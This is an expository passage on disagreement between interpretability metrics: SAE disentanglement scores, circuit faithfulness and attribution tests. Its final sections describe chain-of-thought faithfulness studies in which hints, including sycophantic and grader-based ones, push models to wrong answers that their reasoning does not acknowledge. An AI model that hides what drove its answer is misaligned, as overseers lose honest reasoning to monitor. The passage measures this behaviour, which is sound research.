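The simplest way to find a disagreement is to run two metrics on the same SAEs and compare the rankings. Baker and Li did this with SCR and TPP on two SAEs for Pythia-70M, found opposite rankings, and then ran five checks on possible explanations.

### SCR and TPP on two autoencoders of equal size

One of the two was a Top-K SAE, which keeps the k strongest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero. The other was a variational SAE. In the full version of this design, the encoder adds random noise to each latent's strength. Baker and Li hypothesised that this noise would obscure fine distinctions and leave more general latents. However, the SAE they scored had a fixed noise setting at which the code adds no noise. Its extra penalty then reduces to half the sum of the squared latent strengths, so it was in effect a Top-K SAE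 with a penalty on strong latents.

Both dictionaries had 8,192 latents, but only 1,474 of the variational SAE's were live (in use). It was trained without an auxiliary loss that the Top-K SAE used to revive dead latents. Selective ablation is easier with fewer live latents. Ablating 20 latents removes 1.4% of a dictionary of 1,474 but 0.2% of one with 8,192. A higher score for the variational SAE could therefore have reflected fewer live latents rather than better organisation.

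To remove this advantage, Baker and Li cut the Top-K dictionary down to its most-used latents and scored it at a range of sizes. These are the scores on professors and nurses at 1,474 latents, averaged over top-N values of 2, 5, 10 and 20:

| | Variational SAE | Top-K SAE cut to the same size | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 0.102 | 0.020 | +0.082 |
| TPP | 0.106 | 0.191 | −0.085 |

Baker and Li also shrank the Top-K dictionary by keeping random latents instead of the most-used ones. The variational SAE scored higher on SCR than all 90 random subsets, which covered several sizes, but lower on TPP than both the random and the most-used subsets of its own size. It therefore looks better organised on SCR for some reason other than size, but worse on TPP than an ordinary SAE with the same number of latents.

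### Five checks on the reversal

The variational SAE scored higher on SCR and lower on TPP at each of the four top-N values. The disagreement therefore didn't come from averaging over top-N, as it could have if one extreme score had dominated one of the averages.

Baker and Li also tested whether the choice of test biographies could explain the disagreement. They used a bootstrap, which recalculates a score many times on random resamples of the same data. Over 200 resamples, the 95% interval for the SCR difference ran from +0.024 to +0.150, and the interval for TPP from −0.090 to −0.081. Neither interval includes zero, so the choice of test biographies is unlikely to explain the disagreement. But the SCR interval is about fifteen times as wide, and when each value of top-N is taken separately, it excludes zero only at N = 2. The consistent direction in the first check is therefore weaker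 evidence than it looks. When Baker and Li also resampled the texts used to select latents, the SCR interval widened to between +0.008 and +0.171. SCR may be noisier because it divides by the possible improvement, which is sometimes small, but that doesn't explain why the two averages have opposite signs.

Next, they tested whether the metrics ablate different kinds of latents. They predicted that SCR would select rarely used latents and TPP common ones. Instead, both metrics selected latents between the 55th and 73rd percentiles of usage at every value of top-N. This rules out their explanation, but the selected latents could still differ in other ways. For example, only SCR can select latents that push a probe towards wrong answers.

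To test whether the reversal was specific to professors and nurses, Baker and Li added three more pairs of professions and the Amazon reviews. The variational SAE scored higher on SCR in seven of eight comparisons. On TPP, it scored lower than the most-used latents of the Top-K SAE in both datasets. However, the TPP result on Amazon reviews was about even against random subsets, so the evidence for a reversal is weaker there.

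The cut-down dictionary might have been at a disadvantage because its remaining latents had been trained alongside thousands of others. As a last check, Baker and Li therefore trained a new Top-K SAE with only 1,474 latents. On professors and nurses, it had practically the same SCR score as the cut-down one and a slightly higher TPP score (0.203), which makes the reversal a little larger. Across all eight comparisons, though, replacing the baseline changed its SCR score by 0.075 on average, nearly as much as the original difference of 0.082, and one comparison changed direction. These changes largely cancelled out, and the average SCR advantage was +0.079 with the new baseline and +0.072 with the old one. Cutting down the dictionary did not cause the reversal, but the SCR result for any single pair of classes is sensitive to the choice of baseline.

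All of this evidence comes from one pair of checkpoints, each from a single training run. The bootstrap measures variation between test sets, not between SAEs trained from different random initial values. Elsewhere in the same paper, Baker and Li trained up to 13 copies of each configuration and found that each of six small implementation details, such as the initial scale of the decoder, shifted some measure of reconstruction or latent usage by at least seven times the typical spread between copies. The two checkpoints differ in their auxiliary loss as well as their penalty, so the comparison is weak evidence about variational SAEs in general. It is better evidence about the metrics, because they ranked the same two checkpoints differently, whatever caused the checkpoints to differ. But one pair can't show how often SCR and TPP disagree.

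The squared penalty may explain one half of the reversal, the variational SAE's low TPP score. As Baker and Li point out, the penalty favours spreading a direction over several latents. A single latent with a strength of 4 contributes 16 to the sum of squares, while two latents that share the direction, each with a strength of 2, contribute 8 in total. If the variational SAE spread gender and profession over several latents, ablating a few of them would leave most of each signal in place, and TPP would be low. The penalty doesn't explain why the variational SAE's SCR score was higher than the Top-K SAE's, and Baker and Li did not test the idea on these scores.

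### Other results for the two metrics

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar reversal between Top-K SAEs and designs meant to have a unique solution that training can recover. On Pythia-160M, the Top-K SAE did well on SCR, but one of the new designs, iSAE-ME, outperformed it on TPP. The paper suggests that SCR may be biased towards Top-K SAEs, because a zero in such an SAE clearly means that a concept is absent. This can't be the whole explanation, since TPP also sets latents to zero. SCR also doesn't always favour Top-K SAEs, since the Top-K SAE did worse on it in Baker and Li's comparison.

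*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs trained on randomly selected data with SAEs trained on data chosen by a method labelled FPS. One set of results, at top-N = 20, shows how a reversal can depend on a single score:

| Training tokens | SCR, random | SCR, FPS | TPP, random | TPP, FPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.229 | 0.189 | 0.248 | 0.210 |
| 25 million | 0.200 | 0.196 | 0.260 | 0.215 |
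| 50 million | −0.084 | 0.180 | 0.235 | 0.145 |

Random selection does better than FPS on both SCR and TPP at 5 and 25 million tokens. At 50 million, the order on SCR reverses because random selection's score falls below zero, while the same SAE's TPP score barely changes. A researcher would need to repeat that SCR measurement before treating the reversal as a real difference between the two ways of selecting data. Autointerp and loss recovered disagree more consistently, with FPS doing better on autointerp and random selection doing better on loss recovered at all three token budgets.

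SCR and TPP can also agree with each other but disagree with other disentanglement metrics. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025), fine-tuning Top-K-based SAEs improved SCR and TPP scores but lowered RAVEL and unlearning scores, although the changes were small and inconsistent. In the same paper, SAEs trained to preserve the language model's output matched other SAEs at preserving that output but scored notably lower on SCR, TPP, RAVEL and absorption.

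### How SAEBench ranked the main designs

Karvonen and colleagues compared many more SAEs, and their results show which disagreements follow a pattern. The clearest of these disagreements concerns Matryoshka SAEs, which contain several dictionaries, one inside another, each trained to reconstruct the activation on its own. The smallest dictionary has room only for general concepts, and the larger ones can add detail. The version in SAEBench also uses BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents across a batch of tokens rather than for each token.

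Among SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with 65,000 latents, of which 40 to 200 were active per token, the Matryoshka design scored best on SCR, TPP, RAVEL and absorption. Karvonen and colleagues also rank it best on sparse probing in their paper, but "near best" on their web page. On SCR and absorption, it led the other designs by 30% to 40%. Yet it reconstructed activations less well than Top-K and BatchTopK SAEs with the same number of active latents. Researchers had usually judged new designs by that comparison, which would have made the Matryoshka SAE look like a step backwards. On the artificial data in *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), Matryoshka SAEs also combined the best probing scores with poor reconstruction.

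Reconstruction and disentanglement are different constructs, and a design can improve one at the expense of the other, so this disagreement doesn't show that any metric is invalid. Two other designs in SAEBench show the same trade-off. The p-anneal SAEs had less absorption than the Gated SAEs but worse loss recovered.

SCR, TPP and RAVEL are meant to measure the same property, but they disagree about SAEs with many active latents. Karvonen and colleagues found that TPP and RAVEL scores were unexpectedly high for SAEs with more than 400 active latents per token, well above the usual range of 20 to 200. SCR scores did not show this pattern, even though SCR and TPP come from the same method. The ranking of two SAEs of the same design could therefore reverse between SCR and TPP just because one has more active latents. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that greater sparsity harms disentanglement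 by forcing several concepts into one latent, but this should lower SCR scores too, so it doesn't explain why SCR and TPP differ.

The number of latents also affects the metrics differently. As dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, autointerp and loss recovered generally improved in every design. Absorption got worse, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, and SCR fell for most other designs. Karvonen and colleagues think SCR more likely fell because large dictionaries split one concept over many specific latents than because ablating 20 latents removes a smaller share of a larger dictionary. The fall persisted when they varied the number of ablated latents. If so, a large dictionary suits a researcher who wants easily described latents, but a small one may be better for removing a concept by ablating a few latents.

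Rankings also changed with the language model. The Matryoshka SAEs' advantage on SCR disappeared on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to a small model's weaker representations of professions and demographics. Baker and Li found their reversal on Pythia-70M, which is even smaller, so it may not carry over to larger models.

### Agreement across many metrics

Chanin measured how well a large set of metrics agreed on two panels of four SAEs each, all for Gemma-2-2B. The SAEs in the first panel differ greatly. Two are plain BatchTopK SAEs and two are Matryoshka SAEs, with one of each design using 50 active latents per token and the other using 100. The second panel has four Matryoshka SAEs that differ only in how many nested dictionaries, from one to four, each training step samples. The second panel is closer to the comparisons researchers make when they adjust a design.

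For each metric, Chanin averaged each SAE's scores over its training checkpoints, ranked the four SAEs, and calculated the rank correlation with every other metric. Chanin left out metrics whose scores varied less between SAEs than between checkpoints of one SAE.

| Panel | Metrics compared | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Different designs | 30 | +0.44 |
| Similar Matryoshka SAEs | 17 | +0.08 |

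The metrics agreed moderately on the SAEs with different designs and hardly at all on the similar SAEs. Even a single metric could produce conflicting rankings there at different settings. Sparse probing with k = 1 and with k = 10 correlated at −0.4, and SCR at top-N = 100 correlated negatively with SCR at 2, 10 and 500.

These individual correlations are weak evidence because each is based on only four SAEs. Four SAEs can be ranked in 24 orders, nine of which have a correlation of −0.4 or lower with any given order. Two unrelated metrics would therefore disagree at least this much three times in eight. The average of +0.08 is more informative because it covers 136 pairs of metrics, but every pair ranks the same four SAEs, and each SAE comes from a single training run.

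The +0.44 figure probably overstates how well distinct metrics agree. Chanin counts each setting as a separate metric, so the 30 include several versions of SCR, TPP and sparse probing, as well as closely related measures of reconstruction. The autoencoders in the panel also differ only in design and number of active latents. Metrics that respond to either of these will tend to agree even if they don't measure the same property.

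Low agreement on similar SAEs could come from noise, or from the metrics measuring different properties that each vary a little within the panel. The correlations don't distinguish these explanations, so Chanin also repeated the measurements and training runs. Either way, someone choosing between variants of one design may pick a different variant depending on which metric they use.

### Interpretability scores and steering

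Some researchers use one metric as a stand-in for another property. For example, they may assume that an SAE whose latents are easy to describe will also be good for steering, which means adding a latent's direction to a model's activations to push its output towards a concept. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on 90 SAEs. They trained one for each combination of three language models, five designs (none of them Matryoshka) and six levels of sparsity, all with about 16,000 latents.

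They measured interpretability with SAEBench's autointerp score on 1,000 latents per SAE. For steering, they used the AxBench test suite on 100 of those latents. For each latent, they steered the model's answers to ten instructions at six strengths, used five of the instructions to choose the best strength, and scored the answers to the other five. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

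Wang and colleagues compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two metrics put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Across all 90 SAEs, τ was 0.298, with a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the SAE with the higher interpretability score also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The agreement depended heavily on sparsity. τ was 0.54 among SAEs with about 50 active latents per token, 0.18 at 160 and 320, and −0.22 at 520, though only the value at 50 was clearly different from zero. τ ranged from 0.22 for Gemma-2-2B to 0.46 for Qwen-2.5-3B across language models. Only Gated SAEs had a negative correlation (−0.20) among the five designs, and with 18 SAEs this could easily be chance.

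Ease of description and usefulness for steering are different properties, so a weak correlation between the two metrics does not mean that either is faulty. The autointerp score depends on which inputs activate a latent, while steering depends on the direction the latent adds and how that direction affects later layers. A latent can therefore activate reliably on one topic and still have little effect on the output. The result is still evidence against using the autointerp score to choose an SAE for steering, especially when many latents are active.

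Wang and colleagues then selected the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next token when amplified. This raised the average steering score, which can go up to 2, from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma-2-2B and by similar amounts on the other models. They found almost no relationship between an SAE's interpretability score and its percentage gain from this selection (τ = −0.07). They conclude that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens among the latents that steer best.

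The test doesn't quite support that conclusion. An SAE that improves from 0.05 to 0.15 gains 200%, while one that improves from 0.20 to 0.40 gains 100% but remains much better at steering. SAEs with higher interpretability scores tended to start with higher steering scores, so they had less room for large percentage gains. The interpretability score also still came from a sample of the whole SAE rather than from the selected latents. A more direct test would compare the interpretability and steering scores of the selected latents.

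### How to separate the property from the method

Campbell and Fiske used a table called the multitrait-multimethod matrix to separate the effect of a shared property from that of a shared method. A researcher measures at least two properties, each by at least two methods, and records the correlation between every pair of measurements.

In this invented example for SAEs, the properties are completeness and isolation, the two parts of disentanglement. One method measures the effect of ablation on probes, as TPP does, and the other measures changes in the language model's output, as RAVEL does. The numbers on the diagonal are reliabilities.

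| | Completeness, probes | Isolation, probes | Completeness, output | Isolation, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness, probes | 0.90 | | | |
| Isolation, probes | 0.60 | 0.85 | | |
| Completeness, output | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.90 | |
| Isolation, output | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.85 |

*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), an ergonomics study, summarises how to read such a table. Correlations between measures of the same property by different methods should be clearly above zero. In the example they are 0.35 for completeness and 0.30 for isolation, which is modest evidence of convergent validity. They should also be higher than correlations between different properties measured by different methods, which are 0.20 and 0.15, and they are. Finally, they should be higher than correlations between different properties measured by the same method, but those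 are much higher, at 0.60 and 0.55. An SAE's result therefore depends more on whether the researcher used probes or model output than on which property they meant to measure.

SAEBench doesn't include enough metrics to make a table like this for every property it covers. For example, autointerp is its only measure of interpretability.

Desai and colleagues adapted the table to their 56 AI benchmarks, which also leave many cells empty. They grouped the benchmarks under eleven concepts, four for capabilities and seven for safety, based on what each benchmark's developers said it measured. They dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four whose results depended on prompt format. They then calculated the rank correlation between every pair of the remaining 48 and compared the correlations within concepts with those between concepts.

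Agreement between benchmarks often depended more on how they were scored than on which concept they tested. Desai and colleagues ran a regression on pairs of benchmarks to estimate how much a shared concept and a shared format each contribute to agreement. The formats were multiple choice, free answers that must match a label, and free answers graded by a language model. The coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared concept. When they grouped the formats into only two categories, graded by a language model or not, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept coefficient fell to −0.058. A multiple-choice test of whether models refuse harmful requests also ranked models more similarly to other multiple-choice tests than to other refusal tests.

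Tests of social bias gave a similar result. Desai and colleagues found that a gender test and a race test from the same benchmark agreed more than two different tests of gender bias did. If the tests measured gender bias and racial bias as separate properties, the two gender tests should have agreed more.

They also looked at individual questions to see why BBQ-accuracy ranks models much as reasoning tests do, which the correlations alone could not show. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must answer who is strong. The correct answer is that this can't be determined from the text. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons poorly. Both errors count the same in the accuracy score, which may explain the similar rankings.

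The approach can also support a benchmark. Tests of over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) agreed with one another and correlated negatively with tests of refusal. Their developers intended this, since a model that refuses everything should do well on tests of refusal and badly on tests of over-refusal.

Desai and colleagues warn that low agreement between tests of the same safety concept may reflect a concept with several parts rather than poor tests. They also did not remove the effect of general ability, which could make all capability tests agree. Similarly, filling in Campbell and Fiske's table for SAEs would require comparing SAEs with similar numbers of active latents, or the correlations might mostly reflect sparsity.

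### Why a comparison cannot show which metric is wrong

Researchers developed two metrics of feature absorption for first-letter spelling. Absorption occurs when a latent for a general concept stays off for some tokens because a more specific latent has taken over its role. For example, a latent for "starts with L" might stay off for "lion" because the latent for lions already carries that information. The original metric uses ablation to test whether the model relies on the more specific latent for its answer. SAEBench's version uses projection to measure how much of the activation along the concept's direction comes from that latent.

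In *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, Jakub Dvořák (kubadvorak) applied both metrics to a different concept, whether a token is capitalised. The projection metric detected absorption in 12% of cases on Gemma-2-2B, compared with 3% for random directions. The ablation metric detected none in 727 tokens on that model or in 273 on the larger Gemma-2-9B. Gemma-2-9B identified capitalised tokens with 91% accuracy, so inability to do the task doesn't explain the zero. The ablation metric still detected absorption in spelling at the same layer.

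Dvořák concludes that the projection metric over-reports absorption relative to the ablation metric. This comparison doesn't show that the projection metric is wrong, because it may be detecting either a geometric coincidence or a real substitute that the model doesn't use for this task. A weakness of the ablation metric is that its score depends on how well the model does the task. In spelling, the score rose from 0.011 to 0.030 as the model's accuracy improved from 53% to 97%, while the projection score stayed at about 0.60. Which metric is wrong depends on whether absorption is a property of the SAE or of how the model uses the information, and that can't be determined from the scores. The evidence is also limited to one well-tested concept and one family of SAEs.

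Agreement between metrics also doesn't prove that they measure interpretability. *CE-Bench* (2025) introduces a new interpretability score and checks it against SAEBench on 36 SAEs of six designs, treating SAEBench's results as "ground truth". The two broadly agree that Top-K and p-anneal SAEs are the most interpretable. But the new score varies with sparsity, as many SAEBench metrics do, and this could explain the agreement. If SAEBench's score is biased, a new metric with the same bias will pass this check, while a better metric may fail it.

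Adding a third metric and taking a majority vote can't reliably settle a disagreement, because two of the three may share a fault. Combining SCR and TPP into a single test has the same problem. To find out which metric was wrong about the variational SAE, Baker and Li would have needed a different kind of evidence, such as a case where they already knew the right ranking.

In December 2024, Karvonen and colleagues reported that ReLU SAEs, the basic design with a sparsity penalty, had less absorption than other designs. They found that this ranking was wrong when they trained new SAEs with an improved method and the ReLU SAEs had the most absorption. They concluded that the earlier ReLU SAEs had probably scored well because a large share of their latents were dead.

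## Several faithfulness measures applied to the same explanations

Faithfulness metrics score an explanation of a model's outputs, such as a circuit, a set of highlighted words or the reasoning a model writes before its answer, whereas metrics for sparse autoencoders score a whole dictionary of latents. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes faithfulness, how well an explanation matches what produced the output, from plausibility, how coherent and convincing it seems to people. If a model rejects a loan application because of the applicant's postcode, an explanation that cites low income is plausible but unfaithful.

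People can rate plausibility directly, but their ratings can't replace a test of faithfulness. Sun compared three kinds of highlighted-text explanation, and the kind that did best on most properties showed a trade-off between agreement with human annotators and performance on a standard faithfulness test. Faithfulness, like disentanglement, is a construct, so each test checks for one consequence that a faithful explanation should have.

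### Tests for circuits, highlighted words and written reasoning

A faithful circuit should still perform its task when a researcher ablates the rest of the model. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, use a common version of this test:

F = (m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_model − m_empty)

Here m is the average margin, the score for the right answer minus the score for the strongest wrong answer. The empty circuit is a control in which everything a circuit could include is ablated. If the margin is 3.5 for the full model, 0.5 for the empty circuit and 3.2 for the proposed circuit, F is (3.2 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 0.9. F can exceed 1 because a circuit may favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does.

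Attribution methods score each part of an input for its importance to the output, and a researcher can highlight the words with the highest scores. Sun describes two standard tests of such highlights, where p is the model's confidence in its original answer:

comprehensiveness = p(all words) − p(all words except the highlighted ones)

sufficiency = p(all words) − p(highlighted words only)

Faithful highlights should have a high comprehensiveness score and a sufficiency score near zero. The two tests can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose a model is 95% confident that "a superb and moving film" is a positive review, and the explanation highlights only "superb". If the model is 94% confident from "superb" alone, sufficiency is 0.01, which is very good. If it is still 92% confident without "superb", because "moving" is also enough for the answer, comprehensiveness is 0.03, which is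 very poor.

Written reasoning, often called a chain of thought, is not part of the input, so researchers need other tests for it. In one test, they ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, it should acknowledge the hint in its reasoning. The faithfulness rate is the share of these switches in which it does.

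Researchers can also damage the reasoning, for example by inserting a mistake, and measure whether the answer changes. This tests whether the answer depends on the reasoning, while the hint test checks whether the reasoning mentions what influenced the answer. A model might follow the professor's hint by writing a false chemical argument for answer B, without mentioning the hint, and then choose B because of that argument. Its reasoning would fail the hint test, but damaging the argument could still change the answer.

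### The disagreement problem in explainable AI

Researchers studied disagreement between explanation methods before many of them compared the metrics used to evaluate those methods. Krishna and colleagues named the problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). They interviewed data scientists about what counts as a disagreement, then compared six attribution methods on four datasets. The methods often explained the same prediction differently, and practitioners tended to resolve the conflicts with ad hoc rules.

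Researchers had already questioned whether a trusted faithfulness metric could exist to settle such conflicts. Jacovi and Goldberg argued in 2020 that faithfulness has several valid definitions. According to Sun, Parcalabescu and Frank later argued that common tests of written explanations measure only self-consistency. A model's answer and explanation can change together even if different internal computations produce them. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore proposed comparing the input words that influence the answer with those that influence the explanation. This comparison is closer to the model's internal process, but it relies on attribution methods, which also disagree with one another.

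### A circuit that misses the model's errors

Zhang and colleagues tested whether circuits with a high F also reproduce a model's mistakes. One of the circuits was the 26-head circuit that researchers had worked out by hand in GPT-2 small for sentences about Mary and John. The model chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 test prompts, each with two possible names. Zhang and colleagues ran each circuit on those 884 prompts and on 10,000 that the model got right, then counted how often the circuit chose the same name as the model. The table also includes three circuits found by automated search. All four results use mean ablation.

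| Circuit | F | Same answer when the model is right | Same answer when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Hand-built | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The hand-built circuit gave the right name for 84.8% of the prompts that the model got wrong. This makes it a worse explanation of the model, because a faithful circuit should reproduce the model's errors. Choosing between the two names at random would have reproduced about half of them.

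This failure barely affects F, because F averages over all prompts and the model gets fewer than 1% of them wrong. It would barely affect overall agreement either. When prompts are weighted by how common errors are, the hand-built circuit agrees with the model on 98.8% of them. A rule that always chose the right name would agree on 99.1% without reproducing any of the model's errors.

The comparison also depends on what counts as a good F. The rank correlation between F and error agreement across the four circuits is −0.8 if higher is better, but +1 if closer to 1 is better. The second reading makes more sense for faithfulness, since the Edge Pruning circuit's F of 1.486 means it separates the names much more strongly than the model does. Four circuits can't establish how the measures relate in general, especially as the EAP-IG circuit has 6,498 connections and the ACDC circuit has 402.

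On another task, the measures disagree even if an F closer to 1 is treated as better. A small transformer must predict the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function. A hand-built circuit has an F of 1.017 and reproduces 35.8% of the model's errors. An EAP-IG circuit has an F of 0.651 but reproduces 69.4% of them.

Errors are often close calls, so a small imperfection in a circuit could reverse them without much effect on anything else. To test whether this explains why circuits reproduce errors less well than right answers, Zhang and colleagues compared errors with right answers that had similar margins. On the Mary and John task, every circuit still reproduced right answers better than errors. But on a set of science questions, one circuit for Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 54.9% of errors and 46.7% of the matched right answers, compared with 80.0% of all right answers. Close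 calls therefore explain the gap on some tasks, such as the science questions, but not on the Mary and John task.

A further experiment gives better evidence that the hand-built circuit is missing something real. Zhang and colleagues searched for omitted attention heads and restored them at particular positions in the sentence. On 26,000 new prompts, agreement on errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on right answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions with the same structure reached at most 41.3% on errors. Some of the restored heads carried information about the object in the sentence. When the researchers replaced it with information from a sentence about a "snack", the circuit gave the right name again in 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors.

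F and error agreement therefore measure different things. F measures how much of the model's average preference for the right answer the circuit retains. An F of 0.956 may be informative to a researcher who wants to know which components support success on the task, but it is poor evidence that the circuit explains why the model fails. The scores also depend on the ablation method. When Zhang and colleagues used values from other prompts instead of averages, the hand-built circuit's F fell to 0.644 and its error agreement rose to 40.6%.

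Two researchers may even give the same circuit different scores because they keep different connections when they test it. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task of copying a token from earlier in a sequence. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the connections that the search selected, while source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected connection. For example, if a search selects one of a component's 40 outgoing connections, a source-level test keeps all 40. Source-level evaluation raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points because it scored a larger circuit than the one reported.

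### Attribution metrics with and without a shared method

*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 metrics for explanations that highlight parts of the input. Nine of the metrics concern faithfulness. The study applied 13 attribution methods to four models that process documents such as forms and receipts, using eight datasets. It calculated rank correlations between the metrics across all datasets, models and attribution methods.

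Five of the nine measures correlated strongly with one another. All five remove parts of the document and measure how the model's output changes, but they differ in how they choose the parts and summarise the changes. For example, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) removes the parts with the highest attribution scores first and averages the drops in output. Faithfulness correlation removes random groups of parts and measures whether groups with higher total attribution cause larger drops. Sensitivity-N, which also removes random groups, correlated with other faithfulness metrics at about 0.5 to 0.65.

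Monotonicity and infidelity did not correlate with any other faithfulness metric. Saifullah and colleagues found explanations for this in the raw scores. Monotonicity gives a 1 if the output changes steadily as parts of the input are removed and a 0 otherwise, and slight noise was enough to make most scores 0. Infidelity gave nearly identical scores to almost every method. With so little difference between scores, neither metric could rank the methods reliably, so the missing correlations don't show that the two metrics measure other aspects of faithfulness.

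The strong agreement among the other five measures is also less informative than it looks. They all remove parts of each document, and the researchers used the same replacement values and the same division into parts for all five. In Campbell and Fiske's activity wheel example, a shared method similarly raised the correlation between hunger and thirst. Infidelity adds noise instead of removing parts, so it could have been a more independent check, but its scores varied too little.

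Metrics that share a method may also favour explanations produced in a similar way. Saifullah and colleagues rated occlusion the most faithful method overall. Occlusion scores parts of the input by replacing them and measuring the change in output, which is nearly what the metrics do, with the same replacement values. This similarity can't explain the whole ranking, since raw attention and integrated gradients also ranked in the top four for faithfulness and neither works by removing parts of the input.

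### Two tests that split written explanations differently

In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) applied two faithfulness tests to explanations that models wrote for answers, using six datasets and four models. On average, the tests gave conflicting labels to about half of the explanations.

One test, from the LExT framework, averages three scores. They measure whether the explanation contains the answers to questions generated from it, whether the model changes its prediction when the explanation is rewritten to support another answer, and whether the model detects that information is missing after important keywords are removed. The other test makes a small edit to the explanation so that it supports another answer, then gives the edited version to the model in a new session. The explanation passes if the model switches to that answer. Since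 this is close to the second LExT score, a researcher might expect the two tests to agree fairly often.

The disagreement rate is hard to interpret because the LExT score is a number between 0 and 1, while the editing test gives a pass or fail. To compare them, Dhaini and colleagues labelled the top quarter of LExT scores in each dataset as faithful and the rest as unfaithful. Some disagreement is then inevitable unless exactly a quarter of explanations also pass the editing test. The following rates come from simple arithmetic, not from the study:

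| Share that passes the editing test | Lowest possible disagreement | Expected disagreement if the tests are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0% | 37.5% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 75% | 50% | 62.5% |

If half of the explanations pass the editing test, a disagreement rate of one half could mean that the tests are unrelated. If three quarters pass, the same rate could mean that the tests agree as much as the cutoff allows. A rank correlation between the LExT scores, before the cutoff is applied, and the editing results would be more informative.

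The choice of test still affected model accuracy. Dhaini and colleagues used each test to select explanations for prompts, then compared the model's accuracy with its accuracy when explanations were selected at random. On school mathematics problems, selection by LExT lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy by 0.057, while selection by the editing test lowered it by 0.405. Llama-70B's accuracy rose by 0.350 with LExT and 0.371 with the editing test. These results show that the tests select different explanations. They don't show which test measures faithfulness better, because an explanation can be a useful example without reflecting how the model reached its own answer.

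### Three classifiers for the same reasoning

The hint test checks whether a model's reasoning acknowledges a hint, so someone has to decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, compared three classifiers on 10,276 reasoning traces from 12 open-weight models. In every trace, a hint had made the model switch to a wrong answer.

The traces came from Young's companion study, *Lie to Me* (2026), which used 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The classifier comparison covers five kinds of hint: an expert's or user's opinion (sycophancy), the model's own earlier answer (consistency), information attached to the question (metadata), clues from the grading system (grader) and improperly obtained information (unethical).

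The simplest classifier searches for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested". The second, which Young calls the pipeline, accepts any trace that matches a pattern and sends the rest to three language models, which decide by majority vote. The third is another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, which judges whether the hint served as a reason for the answer.

In one of Young's examples of how faithfulness measures can disagree, a model's reasoning mentions that a professor suggested B, describes a careful analysis of the chemistry, and reports that this analysis also leads to B.

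1. The pattern search finds the reference to the professor and labels the trace faithful.
2. The pipeline accepts the match without consulting its panel and also labels the trace faithful.
3. Sonnet treats the professor's opinion as incidental, because the trace presents the chemistry as the reason, and labels it unfaithful.

Across all traces, the faithfulness rate was 74.4% with the pattern search, 82.6% with the pipeline and 69.7% with Sonnet. The 74.4% is uncertain, since the pattern search's published rates for the five kinds of hint average about 82%. The comparison between the pipeline and Sonnet is more dependable:

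| Hint | Traces | Pipeline rate | Sonnet rate | Faithful only for the pipeline | Faithful only for Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 883 | 2 |
| Consistency | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 267 | 52 |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 151 | 297 |
| Unethical | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 432 | 141 |
| Grader | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 313 | 230 |

The largest gap is 43.4 percentage points, for sycophancy. Chance-corrected agreement there was 0.06, partly because the pipeline labelled nearly every trace faithful and so barely distinguished between them. For grader hints, the gap is only 2.9 points, but the classifiers disagreed on 543 of the 2,829 traces (19%), and most of these disagreements cancelled out in the average. Young's conclusion that the choice of classifier hardly matters for grader hints therefore holds for the average rate but not for individual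 traces.

Model rankings changed too. Qwen3.5-27B was the most faithful of the 12 models according to the pipeline, at 98.9%, but seventh according to Sonnet, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B moved from ninth to third. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.67 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.90). Most of the disagreement comes from these two models, and without them the correlation would be 0.93. Some of it may also come from differences in which hints influenced each model. The score of a model that often follows a professor's opinion will drop more under Sonnet than that of a model that mostly follows grading clues, even if both are equally open about each kind of hint in their reasoning.

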